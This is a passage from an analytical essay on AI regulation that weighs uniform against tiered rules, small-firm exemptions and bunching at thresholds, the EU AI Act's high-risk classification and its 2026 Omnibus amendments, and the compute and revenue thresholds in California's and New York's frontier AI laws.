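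A single standard should also be simpler to enforce, since an inspector doesn't have to establish a firm's class before checking whether it complies. Enforcing a rule based on benefit would be especially laborious, because someone would have to audit what each deployer gained.

These points are plausible, but they rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Lobbying can also influence a uniform rule. A rule that burdens every firm gives them a shared interest in weakening it. Large firms may even want a strict rule, because its fixed costs add little to each loan at a big bank but could drive smaller competitors out of the market.

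Low enforcement costs can also have drawbacks. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* recommends limiting the enforcement agency's budget so that the agency does not force compliance on firms for which complying is too expensive.

### Two EU rules that bind everyone

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, whatever the size of the firm. In 2026, lawmakers softened another uniform rule in the Act but extended this one to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and to systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

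A deployer breaks the new bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and can foreseeably be made to produce the material without much technical modification.

Those safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse, and detecting abuse. They have to suit the particular system. For example, the recitals, which explain the law's aims, mention that when people get round the safeguards on an open-source release, the provider may be able to do less about it. Every provider thus faces the same ban but may need different precautions. Under the recitals, whether safeguards are adequate also depends on the state of the art, so a provider that proves a better filter works may raise the requirement for itself and its competitors.

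Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. It originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In recital 8, the European Union explains that a strict duty would not suit all types of providers and deployers, and that it created extra work for smaller firms in particular. The recital cites experience shared by stakeholders, so those burdened by the duty objected to it even though it applied to everyone.

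Both rules apply to everyone, but they differ in what they prevent and in how much people lose by complying. A clinic, a bank or a shop loses nothing by not making abuse images, and the victim suffers the same injury whether a start-up or a large company built the tool. Lawmakers also give no weight to the profits from such images, so it doesn't matter that one app earns far more than another. They made exceptions where similar output has a legitimate use. For example, doctors may generate intimate images to treat a patient who is unable to consent, and testers may check whether a model's safeguards against child abuse material work.

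Literacy training costs every firm money, but its value depends on what the staff do. Suppose a course costs $2,000 a year. In the earlier invented figures, 10,000 clinic visits carry $50,000 of expected harm, so the course pays for itself if it prevents 4% of that. A help desk with 20,000 chats a year has $1,000 of expected harm, so the course would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every mistake.

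Lawmakers kept one duty for both the clinic and the help desk, and made it light enough for the help desk. The clinic is still supposed to consider how it uses AI and whom that affects, but like the help desk, it no longer has to reach any set level. Lawmakers could have kept the duty strict if it had covered only deployers whose staff could seriously hurt someone by trusting a wrong answer.

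## Should small firms or small models face lighter rules?

The EU relaxed its staff-training requirement for firms of every size, partly because small firms found it a burden. Lawmakers often exempt only the small firms instead and leave the rule unchanged for the rest. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for instance, covers only employers with at least 15 staff.

Regulators usually use size as a substitute for benefit. They can't see what a deployer gains from AI, but they can count employees, look up revenue or ask how much computing went into training a model. Whether size is a good basis for a rule depends on what it indicates in a given case, which could be what a firm can afford, what it gains or how much harm it can do.

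### The fixed-cost argument

Suppose a rule requires deployers to test an AI system and keep records. Compliance costs each firm $30,000 a year plus $1 per use, and prevents $3 of harm per use. A firm with 100,000 uses a year pays $1.30 per use, less than half the value of the harm prevented. A firm with 2,000 uses pays $16 per use, more than five times that value. Cost and benefit are equal at 15,000 uses, so a lawmaker might exempt every firm below that.

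In *Does Size Matter?*, Bradford writes the average cost of complying as FC/size + *f*(size)/size, where FC is the fixed cost and *f*(size) is the cost that grows with the firm. If *f*(size) grows in proportion to size, the second term is constant and only the first falls as the firm gets bigger. The benefits of a rule generally rise in proportion to size, so a rule can be worthwhile overall and still cost more than it saves at the smallest firms.

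Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, studied a tax on harm that costs both the firm and the agency money to collect. They found that when compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms, a tiered rule can make some people better off and nobody worse off, but only under certain circumstances.

Bradford's model supports exemptions, but the case becomes ambiguous once he counts practical matters such as the transaction costs of the exemption itself. Small firms can also share compliance costs by buying from the same supplier. Bradford mentions suppliers that sell standard pension plans to small employers, which spreads the cost of designing a plan over many clients. An AI provider that tests a system once for all its customers spreads the cost of testing in much the same way.

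The break-even size also depends on how much harm the rule prevents. If it prevented $31 of harm per use instead of $3, it would be worth applying to any firm with more than 1,000 uses. If it prevented only five cents per use, no firm of any size should have to follow it, because checking each use costs $1. The rule is therefore likely to be needed at a clinic with 10,000 uses but not at a help desk with the same number.

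### What firms do near the threshold

The calculation so far assumes that firms stay the same size. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, firms differ in productivity, but the regulator can see only how much each one produces, so it exempts every firm whose output is below a threshold. Regulated output still does some harm, but less per unit than exempt output.

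The rule from the last example illustrates this. Each use earns a firm $10 and does $4 of harm to other people without the checks, or $1 with them. Each additional use costs more to serve than the last, so each firm has a natural size *N*, the number of uses it would choose if there were no rule. Serving *q* uses costs the firm 5*q*²/*N* dollars. The lawmaker exempts firms with up to 15,000 uses, the break-even figure.

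| Firm | Uses with no rule | Uses with rule and exemption | Profit | Harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5,000 | 5,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 15,000 | $112,500 | $60,000 | $52,500 |
| Large | 60,000 | 54,000 | $213,000 | $54,000 | $159,000 |

The small firm carries on as before. Without an exemption it would close, because it could earn only about $20,000 before paying the $30,000 fixed cost. The large firm complies, since shrinking to 15,000 uses would cost it far more than the checks do.

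The medium firm turns away half its customers to stay exempt. It makes $112,500 by shrinking, but would make only $91,500 if it complied and served 27,000 uses. Society would be better off if it complied, because harm would fall to $27,000 and the net gain would rise from $52,500 to $64,500. With these numbers, every firm with a natural size between 15,000 and about 37,000 uses ends up at exactly 15,000, a pattern economists call bunching.

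The break-even threshold is therefore too high. With a threshold of 10,000 uses, the small firm would still be exempt, but the medium firm would have to shrink so much to qualify that it would choose to comply instead. The three firms' total net gain would rise from $216,500 to $228,500.

### Why expensive rules don't always need bigger exemptions

It seems obvious that the more a rule costs, the more firms a lawmaker should exempt. Kaplow shows that this doesn't follow.

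In this example, a firm with a natural size of about 36,900 uses is indifferent between complying and shrinking. Shrinking saves it $63,000 in compliance costs but loses it $63,000 in earnings from the customers it turns away. These are also real gains and losses to society, so they cancel there too, leaving only the change in harm. The firm would do about $33,000 of harm if it complied and $60,000 if it shrank, so raising the threshold just enough to make it shrink would cost society about $27,000.

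Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they affect which firms are close to shrinking. Suppose the fixed cost rises from $30,000 to $36,000. The simple break-even calculation then raises the threshold from 15,000 uses to 18,000. But the higher cost also gives the medium firm more reason to shrink. It would no longer comply with a threshold of 11,000, so the lawmaker has to lower the threshold to about 10,000 to keep it under the rule. It is better to raise the threshold to 18,000 and leave the medium firm unregulated only when the fixed cost passes $40,500.

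Shrinking can even be the better outcome. If the checks left $2 of harm per use instead of $1, the medium firm would do $54,000 of harm while complying, and society would gain more if it stayed small and exempt. But Kaplow finds that it can be best to have no exemption, however expensive compliance is. That can happen when an unchecked use does far more harm than the $10 it is worth.

This is hard for a regulator, who would have to know how many firms of each kind there are and how much harm they do with and without the rule. Kaplow's remedy is to charge firms for the harm that remains. If firms paid $4 for each unchecked use and $1 for each checked one, the lawmaker could make the checks voluntary. The medium and large firms would choose them, the small one wouldn't, and the total gain would reach $237,000. Few governments charge for harm this way, and for AI someone would first have to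 measure the harm per use.

### What happened with other exemptions

Kaplow cites several studies of how firms adjust to thresholds like these. In the best known, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen examined the distortions from French labour rules that apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In the United States, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting. According to Holder, Karim and Robin, those companies produced lower-quality reports than companies only moderately above the threshold.

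There is also evidence that exempt firms cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. American regulators rarely inspected small plants, and Becker and Henderson found signs that production moved to new small plants and worsened air pollution. Small manufacturers in China had also faced less regulatory attention, and they caused so much of the country's water pollution that the government decided in 2015 to shut many of them down.

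Small firms also often can't pay for the damage they do, and when they can't, lawsuits don't deter them. Ringleb and Wiggins found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries that were exposed to liability. Economists usually treat this inability to pay as a reason to regulate, but lawmakers often exempt the firms least able to pay.

These studies are about pollution, employment and accounting, and none of them measures how strongly AI companies would react. That presumably depends on how much a company gains by staying below the threshold. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, conclude that tiered rules can raise the net benefit to society but can also discourage small firms from growing. A study of Portugal by Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro suggests that even minor differences add up. It found that small costs accumulated gradually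 as firms grew, with no jump at any single size.

### What the EU relaxes for smaller companies

In the EU AI Act, the duties on a high-risk system depend on what the system is for, and a company's size affects only how the company has to meet them. Since July 2026 most of this relief has covered small mid-caps as well as small and medium-sized enterprises. A small mid-cap is a company that has outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized one but, as the trade association ACT (2026) summarises it, still has under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. The amending regulation changed these points:

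- Small mid-caps, like smaller firms, may give their technical documentation in a simplified form that the Commission will draw up. The outside bodies that assess products have to accept it.
- A provider's quality management system, its internal procedures for keeping a product within the rules, has to be proportionate to the provider's size. The text now names small mid-caps here too, but adds that every provider must keep the degree of rigour needed for the system to comply.
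- Both groups get priority access to any EU-level sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them.
- For most violations, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is now a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The usual maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks €3 million instead of €15 million.

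One concession lets only medium-sized and smaller firms meet some parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. Until 2026, only the very smallest firms could do this. The firm must not have partner or linked enterprises, so a large group can't claim the relief through a small subsidiary.

These provisions reduce the fixed part of the compliance cost without lowering the safety level a high-risk system has to reach, so other people remain as well protected as before, at least on paper. The fixed-cost argument supports this kind of relief more than it supports an outright exemption.

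The relief may be too small to matter much to a start-up. ACT, which lobbied for it, cites Commission impact assessments as showing that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. A cost of €300,000 would be 15% of annual turnover for a firm with €2 million and 0.2% for one with €150 million, and a shorter form won't close that gap. The companies that gained most in 2026 were also better able to pay.

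The European Union justifies the extension partly on the grounds, given in Recital 6, that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms and that the law should ease the transition when a company outgrows the smaller category. With the extension, companies lose most of the relief at 750 employees instead of 250, but a threshold remains. A company with 749 employees seems unlikely to stop hiring because of a documentation form, though the lower fines might matter a little more.

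The lighter documentation and quality rules have no practical effect yet, because the duties they soften haven't begun. Those duties start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The lighter rules also apply mainly to providers. A clinic that only uses a system somebody else built doesn't have to write technical documentation, so simplifying that documentation doesn't help it.

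### Compute and revenue thresholds for large models

Rules for the most capable models use a different measure of size, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. Providers of models below that threshold still have the basic duties for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments did not change these rules, and ACT complains that small companies got no relief.

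California's compute threshold is ten times the European one. Under Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only developers that meet both thresholds face the full set of duties. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue and no such model has no duties under the law, and neither does a developer whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, although that model would be well over the European threshold.

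The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) will use the same two thresholds when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and lawmakers then aligned it with California's law. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

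| Duty in California and New York | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
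| File ownership details and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |

The basic facts are easy to provide, such as a contact address, the release date, the languages and the intended uses. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York is also more lenient with smaller developers that break the rules. In the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the act, the civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but that penalty clause doesn't cover them if they fail to do so.

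### Do these thresholds track harm?

Revenue is an imperfect proxy for ability to pay. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but hasn't sold anything counts as small, even if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't count as large until the following January. Counting affiliates' revenue does stop a rich parent company from qualifying as small by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

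Revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a developer could cause. The fixed-cost argument works because a small firm usually does little damage, but the state laws are about catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so a safety plan that halved the chance would be worth $500,000 a year whether the developer had revenue of $50 million or $5 billion. More customers may mean more chances for misuse, but one customer with a dangerous model can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

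There is a case for sparing small frontier developers some paperwork, but it is much harder to defend excusing them from having a safety plan, especially when they have paid for a frontier-scale training run. The first version of New York's act also had a cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $100 million in computing. Lawmakers were right to drop the test, because if the price of computing had halved, a model that cost $120 million to train would have cost $60 million, and its developer would have fallen outside the law with the same model.

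Training compute is a better proxy for harm than firm size, because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet know how dangerous the model will be. But the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After a little over two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵. The new model would be as dangerous as the one that had triggered the rules, but its developer would have no duties in California and would be right at the European threshold.

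A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time. Developers keep spending more on training, so models well behind the frontier will cross 10²⁶ operations too. California's lawmakers expected both problems. They wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider whether developers can predict if the act will cover them and whether outsiders can check. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

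Models with published weights are a harder problem, because a company can get a very capable model without training one. California counts the computing used for fine-tuning towards a model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, enough computing itself to pass the threshold. A five-person firm could download a frontier model, spend a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards and offer the result to the public. The firm would be below both thresholds and wouldn't even have to report an incident. Updating the thresholds wouldn't help, because one low enough to cover that firm would also cover thousands of harmless ones.

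None of the thresholds measures what deployers gain. The clinic, the bank and the help desk can all rent the same model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and its provider has the same duties whichever of them is the customer. Revenue comes closest, but it includes the provider's income from everything it sells, and most of that can come from a search engine or a cloud business.

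## How does the EU AI Act sort systems, and how has the sorting worked?

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers of large models have extra duties. For most other AI in the European Union, the rules depend on what a system is for.

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems, whether high-risk or not, must also meet transparency rules. The rest face little beyond a light duty to train staff. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, the Act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028. The main high-risk duties have not started, so there is no evidence yet on whether they reduce harm.

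### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route to high-risk status is through product law. Annex I of the Act lists about 20 EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current test in Article 6(1). An AI system can be high-risk if it is one of these products or if the provider intends it as a safety component of one. In both cases, it is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

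A system that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone is high-risk if the lift needs an outside assessment. A system that predicts the best floor for an empty lift to wait on is a convenience, and isn't high-risk unless its failure could hurt somebody.

The second route, under Article 6(2), is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. For example, the list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not a company's.

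On both routes, the class depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider declares in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore change a system's class by changing how it describes the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder to avoid the high-risk class this way. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would regard those uses as intended and the assistant as high-risk. The assistant would also be high-risk if its terms of service excluded recruitment but its advertisements showed it ranking job applicants.

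### The exception for minor tasks

Some systems on the Annex III list do very little. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, which are easiest to see in examples from schools and recruitment:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format.
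- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, for example to show that a teacher has started marking more harshly, and doesn't replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating an applicant's certificates.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, even if a human makes the final decision. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work or their financial situation.

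Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in a public EU database, so outsiders can see who has used the exception. But a provider that concludes its system was never on the list doesn't have to register it, even though that decision may be just as questionable.

### Transparency duties

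Article 50 applies to certain systems whatever their risk class. If a system interacts with people, its provider must make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial.

Deployers must tell people when they use AI to infer their emotions or sort them by biometric data, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

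The labelling requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) from BEUC, the European consumer organisation.

### How the Act would treat the clinic, the bank and the help desk

Suppose the clinic, the bank and the retailer were all in the EU.

The clinic's tool flags possible mistakes in diagnosis and treatment. EU law generally treats such software as a medical device, and most of it needs an outside assessment, so the tool would be high-risk through the product route. If the provider sold it only to type up notes, it would probably be neither a medical device nor high-risk.

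The bank's system assesses people's creditworthiness, a use listed in Annex III. The bank cannot claim the exception for preparatory tasks, even if the model only drafts a recommendation, because the model profiles applicants.

The retailer's help desk is on neither list, so the Act requires little more than that customers know they are talking to an AI. This holds even if a customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, because the Act classifies a system by what it is for, not by everything people might ask it.

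| System | Captured benefit per 1,000 uses | Expected external harm per 1,000 uses | Class | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's diagnosis checker | $1,000 | $5,000 | High-risk (product) | August 2028 |
| Bank's loan assessor | $18,000 | $5,000 | High-risk (listed use) | December 2027 |
| Retailer's help desk | $1,000 | $50 | Transparency only | August 2026 |

The deployer's gain does not affect a system's class or the deployer's duties. The bank's system is in the same class as the clinic's, although the bank gains 18 times as much. The help desk gains the same amount as the clinic, but its system is in a different class. If the bank stopped making money from its system, its duties would stay the same. A similar system used only for loans to companies would not be high-risk, even if it earned the bank more. Benefit to society matters only when the Commission considers adding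 uses to the high-risk list or removing them.

With these invented figures, the classes match expected harm well. But the Commission and lawmakers classified whole categories of use, and harm can vary a lot within a category. A shop that uses AI to decide who may pay for €50 shoes in instalments is assessing creditworthiness, so its system is in the same class as one that decides on mortgages, although a wrong refusal does far less damage.

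### What high-risk providers and deployers must do

The provider has most of the work. According to Osborne Clarke, it must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before sale against measures chosen in advance;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing;
- build in automatic records, and ways for a person to understand, override and stop the system;
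- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions;
- write technical documentation, keep it for ten years and run a quality management system;
- complete a conformity assessment, which is the formal check that the system meets the requirements, and affix the CE mark;
- register the system if it is on the Annex III list, with some exceptions;
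- correct, withdraw or recall the system if it turns out to break the rules.

The deployer has to:

- follow the instructions and give competent staff the authority to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents;
- keep the automatic records for at least six months;
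- inform employees before using the system at work.

Some further duties apply only to systems on the Annex III list. The bank must assess how its system could affect applicants' fundamental rights before using it, and must tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide on their loans. The clinic has neither duty under these articles, because its system is high-risk through product law. Its patients may still have rights to information under other laws.

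The route also determines who checks the provider's work. For every listed use except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a bank can start using a loan-assessment system that no outsider has checked. An outside body must assess the clinic's tool because device law already requires it.

None of these duties sets a numerical safety level. The provider must reduce risks until those remaining are "judged to be acceptable" and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. How strict the safety baseline is will depend largely on unfinished technical standards and on what national authorities accept. In principle, this allows the shoe shop's system to need less testing than the mortgage system in the same class, but it also gives a careless provider a good deal of room to do too little.

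### What compliance is supposed to cost

The official cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, and a deployer would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Without oversight, which the deployer pays for, the provider's costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

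A study for the Commission estimated that a provider with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it. This is much more than the lower estimate, which is for a company that already has most of the procedures. ACT's figure of hundreds of thousands of euros per product probably comes from this study.

Financial institutions can count the internal controls that financial law already requires towards the Act's quality management duty, but they must still meet its requirements for risk management, monitoring of systems in use and incident reporting. A bank that builds its own loan assessor has therefore already done much of the work. A start-up that makes a tool for clinics has to pay the full fixed cost, but it can spread it over its customers. With 200 clinics, setting up the quality system would cost about €1,000 to €1,650 per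 clinic.

All of these figures are forecasts from before lawmakers had settled the Act. Actual costs won't be known until companies have to comply.

### Can people tell which class a system belongs in?

Sorting uses into tiers helps only if most of them are put in the right tier. The earlier example had four uses, with harms from 100/*s* to 10,000/*s* at safety level *s*. A lenient tier for the two safer uses and a strict tier for the other two did better than a single standard. The best standards are about 16 for the lenient tier and 79 for the strict one. If one use is put in the wrong tier, the total changes as follows.

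| Sorting | Total cost and harm |
|---|---|
| Every use in the right tier | 379 |
| Safest use wrongly in the strict tier | 438 |
| Second most dangerous use wrongly in the lenient tier | 443 |
| Most dangerous use wrongly in the lenient tier | 822 |
| One standard for all four | 456 |

Most single sorting mistakes remove much of the gain from tiers but still leave society slightly better off than with one standard. Putting the most dangerous use in the lenient tier is far worse than having no tiers at all. The provider is also tempted to make this mistake, because it saves 63 in safety costs while other people bear the extra harm.

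Early surveys suggested many systems would be hard to classify. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, reviewed 106 business systems and judged 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. It worked from drafts of the Act, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

The best recent evidence comes from Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, who watched practitioners use the final 2024 text. They built an online questionnaire that classifies AI systems, and two legal experts checked the questions. All 78 participants worked for one global company with more than 100,000 employees.

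In the first round, 11 people classified a real system from their own work while the researchers watched. They had trouble with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component", partly because EU machinery law defines a safety component differently, so someone who knew that law could get the answer wrong without noticing. Several people also misclassified their systems because they thought about how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Of the 10 who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool on their own.

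In the second round, 67 people used the tool without an observer, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine said they had trouble determining whether a product law covers their system and requires an outside assessment. Answering that question may require knowing the details of some 20 other laws.

Participants looked up definitions and examples most often. Only 9% clicked to find an expert's contact details, though in the survey participants rated having an expert available as the most helpful feature.

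The study shows where people get stuck, but Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how often people chose the wrong class. The difficulties could be greater elsewhere, since these participants had explanations and examples to consult. They could also be smaller in practice, since the participants worked alone and might normally rely on their company's compliance department. The researchers collected their data before February 2025, when the Commission published its guidance on what counts as an AI system, and well before lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component.

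### When providers would rather not know

The people in that study were trying to find the right answer, but others may choose a way of measuring risk to put a system in a lower class. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls this "risk hacking".

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the Commission has never published a method for calculating it. Even the probability is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations a year. The provider could truthfully report either a 0.001% risk per conversation or about ten conversations with seriously harmful advice per year.

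The provider could also test the chatbot on only 1,000 conversations. There is a 99% chance that none of them would be harmful, and the provider could then put the risk at zero if it estimates probability only from what it has observed. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this gives providers a reason to collect less data.

Combining probability and severity raises another difficulty. Suppose one system does €100 of harm once in every 100 uses and another does €10 million of harm once in every 10 million uses. Expected harm is €1 per use for both, so a regulator who looked only at expected harm would treat them alike. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act is better read as putting severity first. On this reading, lawmakers listed uses where the harm could be severe, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to cause it.

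That reading fits the list reasonably well. Sorting by severity also has a practical advantage, because severity is often easier to judge in advance than the probability of something that has never happened. But it can impose heavy duties on systems with little expected harm.

Risk hacking is still a prediction. Providers have had little reason to do it because the main duties are not yet in force, and nobody has measured how common it is. The public database should eventually make it easier to study. But providers that use the exception will have to upload less information than the 2024 Act required, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by nine civil-society groups. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration altogether.

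### The Commission's guidelines

Clear examples would help people who are honestly confused, and the Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples by February 2, 2026. The Commission published a draft on May 19. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until July 23 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version still appeared to be pending in early December.

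The guidelines won't be binding even when they are final, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are likely to start from them, so a provider that disagrees with them would need to be able to explain why.

The draft also came out before lawmakers had formally adopted the new definition of a safety component, so companies that make AI for regulated products have particular reason to wait for the final text.

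### What lawmakers changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, made three main changes to the rules for high-risk systems.

The first change delayed the Act's duties. Those for the Annex III list moved by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union explains in recital 2 that technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were all late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

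Standards turn the Act's vague requirements into specific ones. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and the authorities may disagree.

But standards are voluntary, as Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* when the Commission proposed the delay. A provider can show in other ways that it complies. The law does need an authority in each country to enforce it, and many governments had not finished setting one up. Caroli therefore considers the governments' delays the more important reason for the postponement. If so, the governments that voted for the postponement are partly responsible for it.

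The second change was to the definition of a safety component. The 2024 definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but left "safety function" undefined. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, with no bearing on safety, don't count.

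It is unclear how much this narrows the high-risk class, because lawmakers kept the clause covering components whose failure would be dangerous. An AI controller that adjusts a boiler's pressure to save energy is still a safety component if a fault could make the boiler burst. The new wording should settle some easy cases, such as the lift that chooses where to wait. It is less help to the nine participants who didn't know whether a product law required an outside assessment. On that point, lawmakers clarified only that an assessment for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, doesn't make a system high-risk.

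The third change deals with overlap between the AI Act and product law. A company that makes medical devices, for example, already has to manage their risks under device law. Where a product law protects people at least as well as a duty in the AI Act, the Commission can now limit the AI Act duty. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify where this applies, and it must not lower the overall level of protection.

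Lawmakers went further for machinery. AI in machines now comes mainly under machinery law, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly.

### Too little change, or too much?

Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus did too little or too much. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act is too demanding and its main problems are in its design. For instance, its standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, but one that suits hospitals may be nearly useless for schools. The Omnibus lets a single outside body check a product under both the AI Act and product law, but few bodies are qualified to do both. A company that didn't know in 2026 which assessments it needed may still not know in 2027.

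Consumer and civil-society groups object that people have lost protection. BEUC notes that companies can use AI in recruitment, credit scoring and insurance until December 2027 without having to prove it is safe. It also warns that the machinery rules were not written for AI. AlgorithmWatch adds that AI in machines can set the pace of work and monitor employees, which a law about physical safety may not address. The groups also complain that lawmakers rushed the changes through without a proper impact assessment. BEUC worries in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* that the Commission will use its new power over overlapping duties to weaken the Act further.

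These complaints are compatible. Except for machinery, the method of sorting has barely changed. Credit scoring is still on the list, the exception for minor tasks has the same four conditions, and systems that profile people still don't qualify for it. Raposo is right that a provider who found the sorting confusing before will mostly find it confusing now. But delaying the duties is a loss for the people they would have protected.

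The size of that loss depends on whether the duties would have worked in August 2026. In the invented figures, a bank handles a million loan applications and causes $5 million of external harm a year. If the duties prevented a fifth of that harm, 16 months of delay would cost applicants about $1.3 million at this one bank. If the bank had no usable standard and no authority to answer to, it might have produced documents and prevented almost nothing, in which case the delay would cost applicants very little. The official reasons for the delay suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, at least for the first months. They give weaker support for delaying the full 16 months in countries that already had an authority.

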